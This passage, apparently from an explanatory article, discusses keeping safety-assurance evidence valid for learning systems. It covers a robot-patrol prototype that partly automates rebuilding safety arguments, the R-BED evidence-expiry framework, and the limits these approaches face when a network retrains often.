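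The detector's shield could be the evidence that it never sends a lock command during a fire alarm. If the detector then learned to recognise drones, that evidence would still hold as long as the shield and its connections stayed the same. The claim that it spots 95% of people in dark corridors would need to be checked again, because the same network recognises both people and drones.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. They demonstrated it on a model of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. Their software rebuilds part of the safety argument when the results from one verification tool change, but engineers still have to link the other tool's results by hand. The demonstration supports the claim that software can save some of this labour, but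 it did not involve a system that learns or any updates after deployment.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) labels each piece of evidence with an expiry date, the exact configuration it describes, and the components it depends on. Changing a component then invalidates only the evidence that depends on it. The expiry date is particularly useful for a learner, because burglars may change their methods while the detector stays the same. Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented agent that issues refunds, and states that none of the framework has been empirically validated.

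Both proposals save the most work when engineers can tell which claims a change affects. They usually can when they replace a camera or add a rule to a shield. But if the detector retrains its whole network every night, almost every claim about what it recognises depends on the weights that changed. The engineers would then have to reopen those claims each morning, and would save work only on the parts of the system that don't learn.
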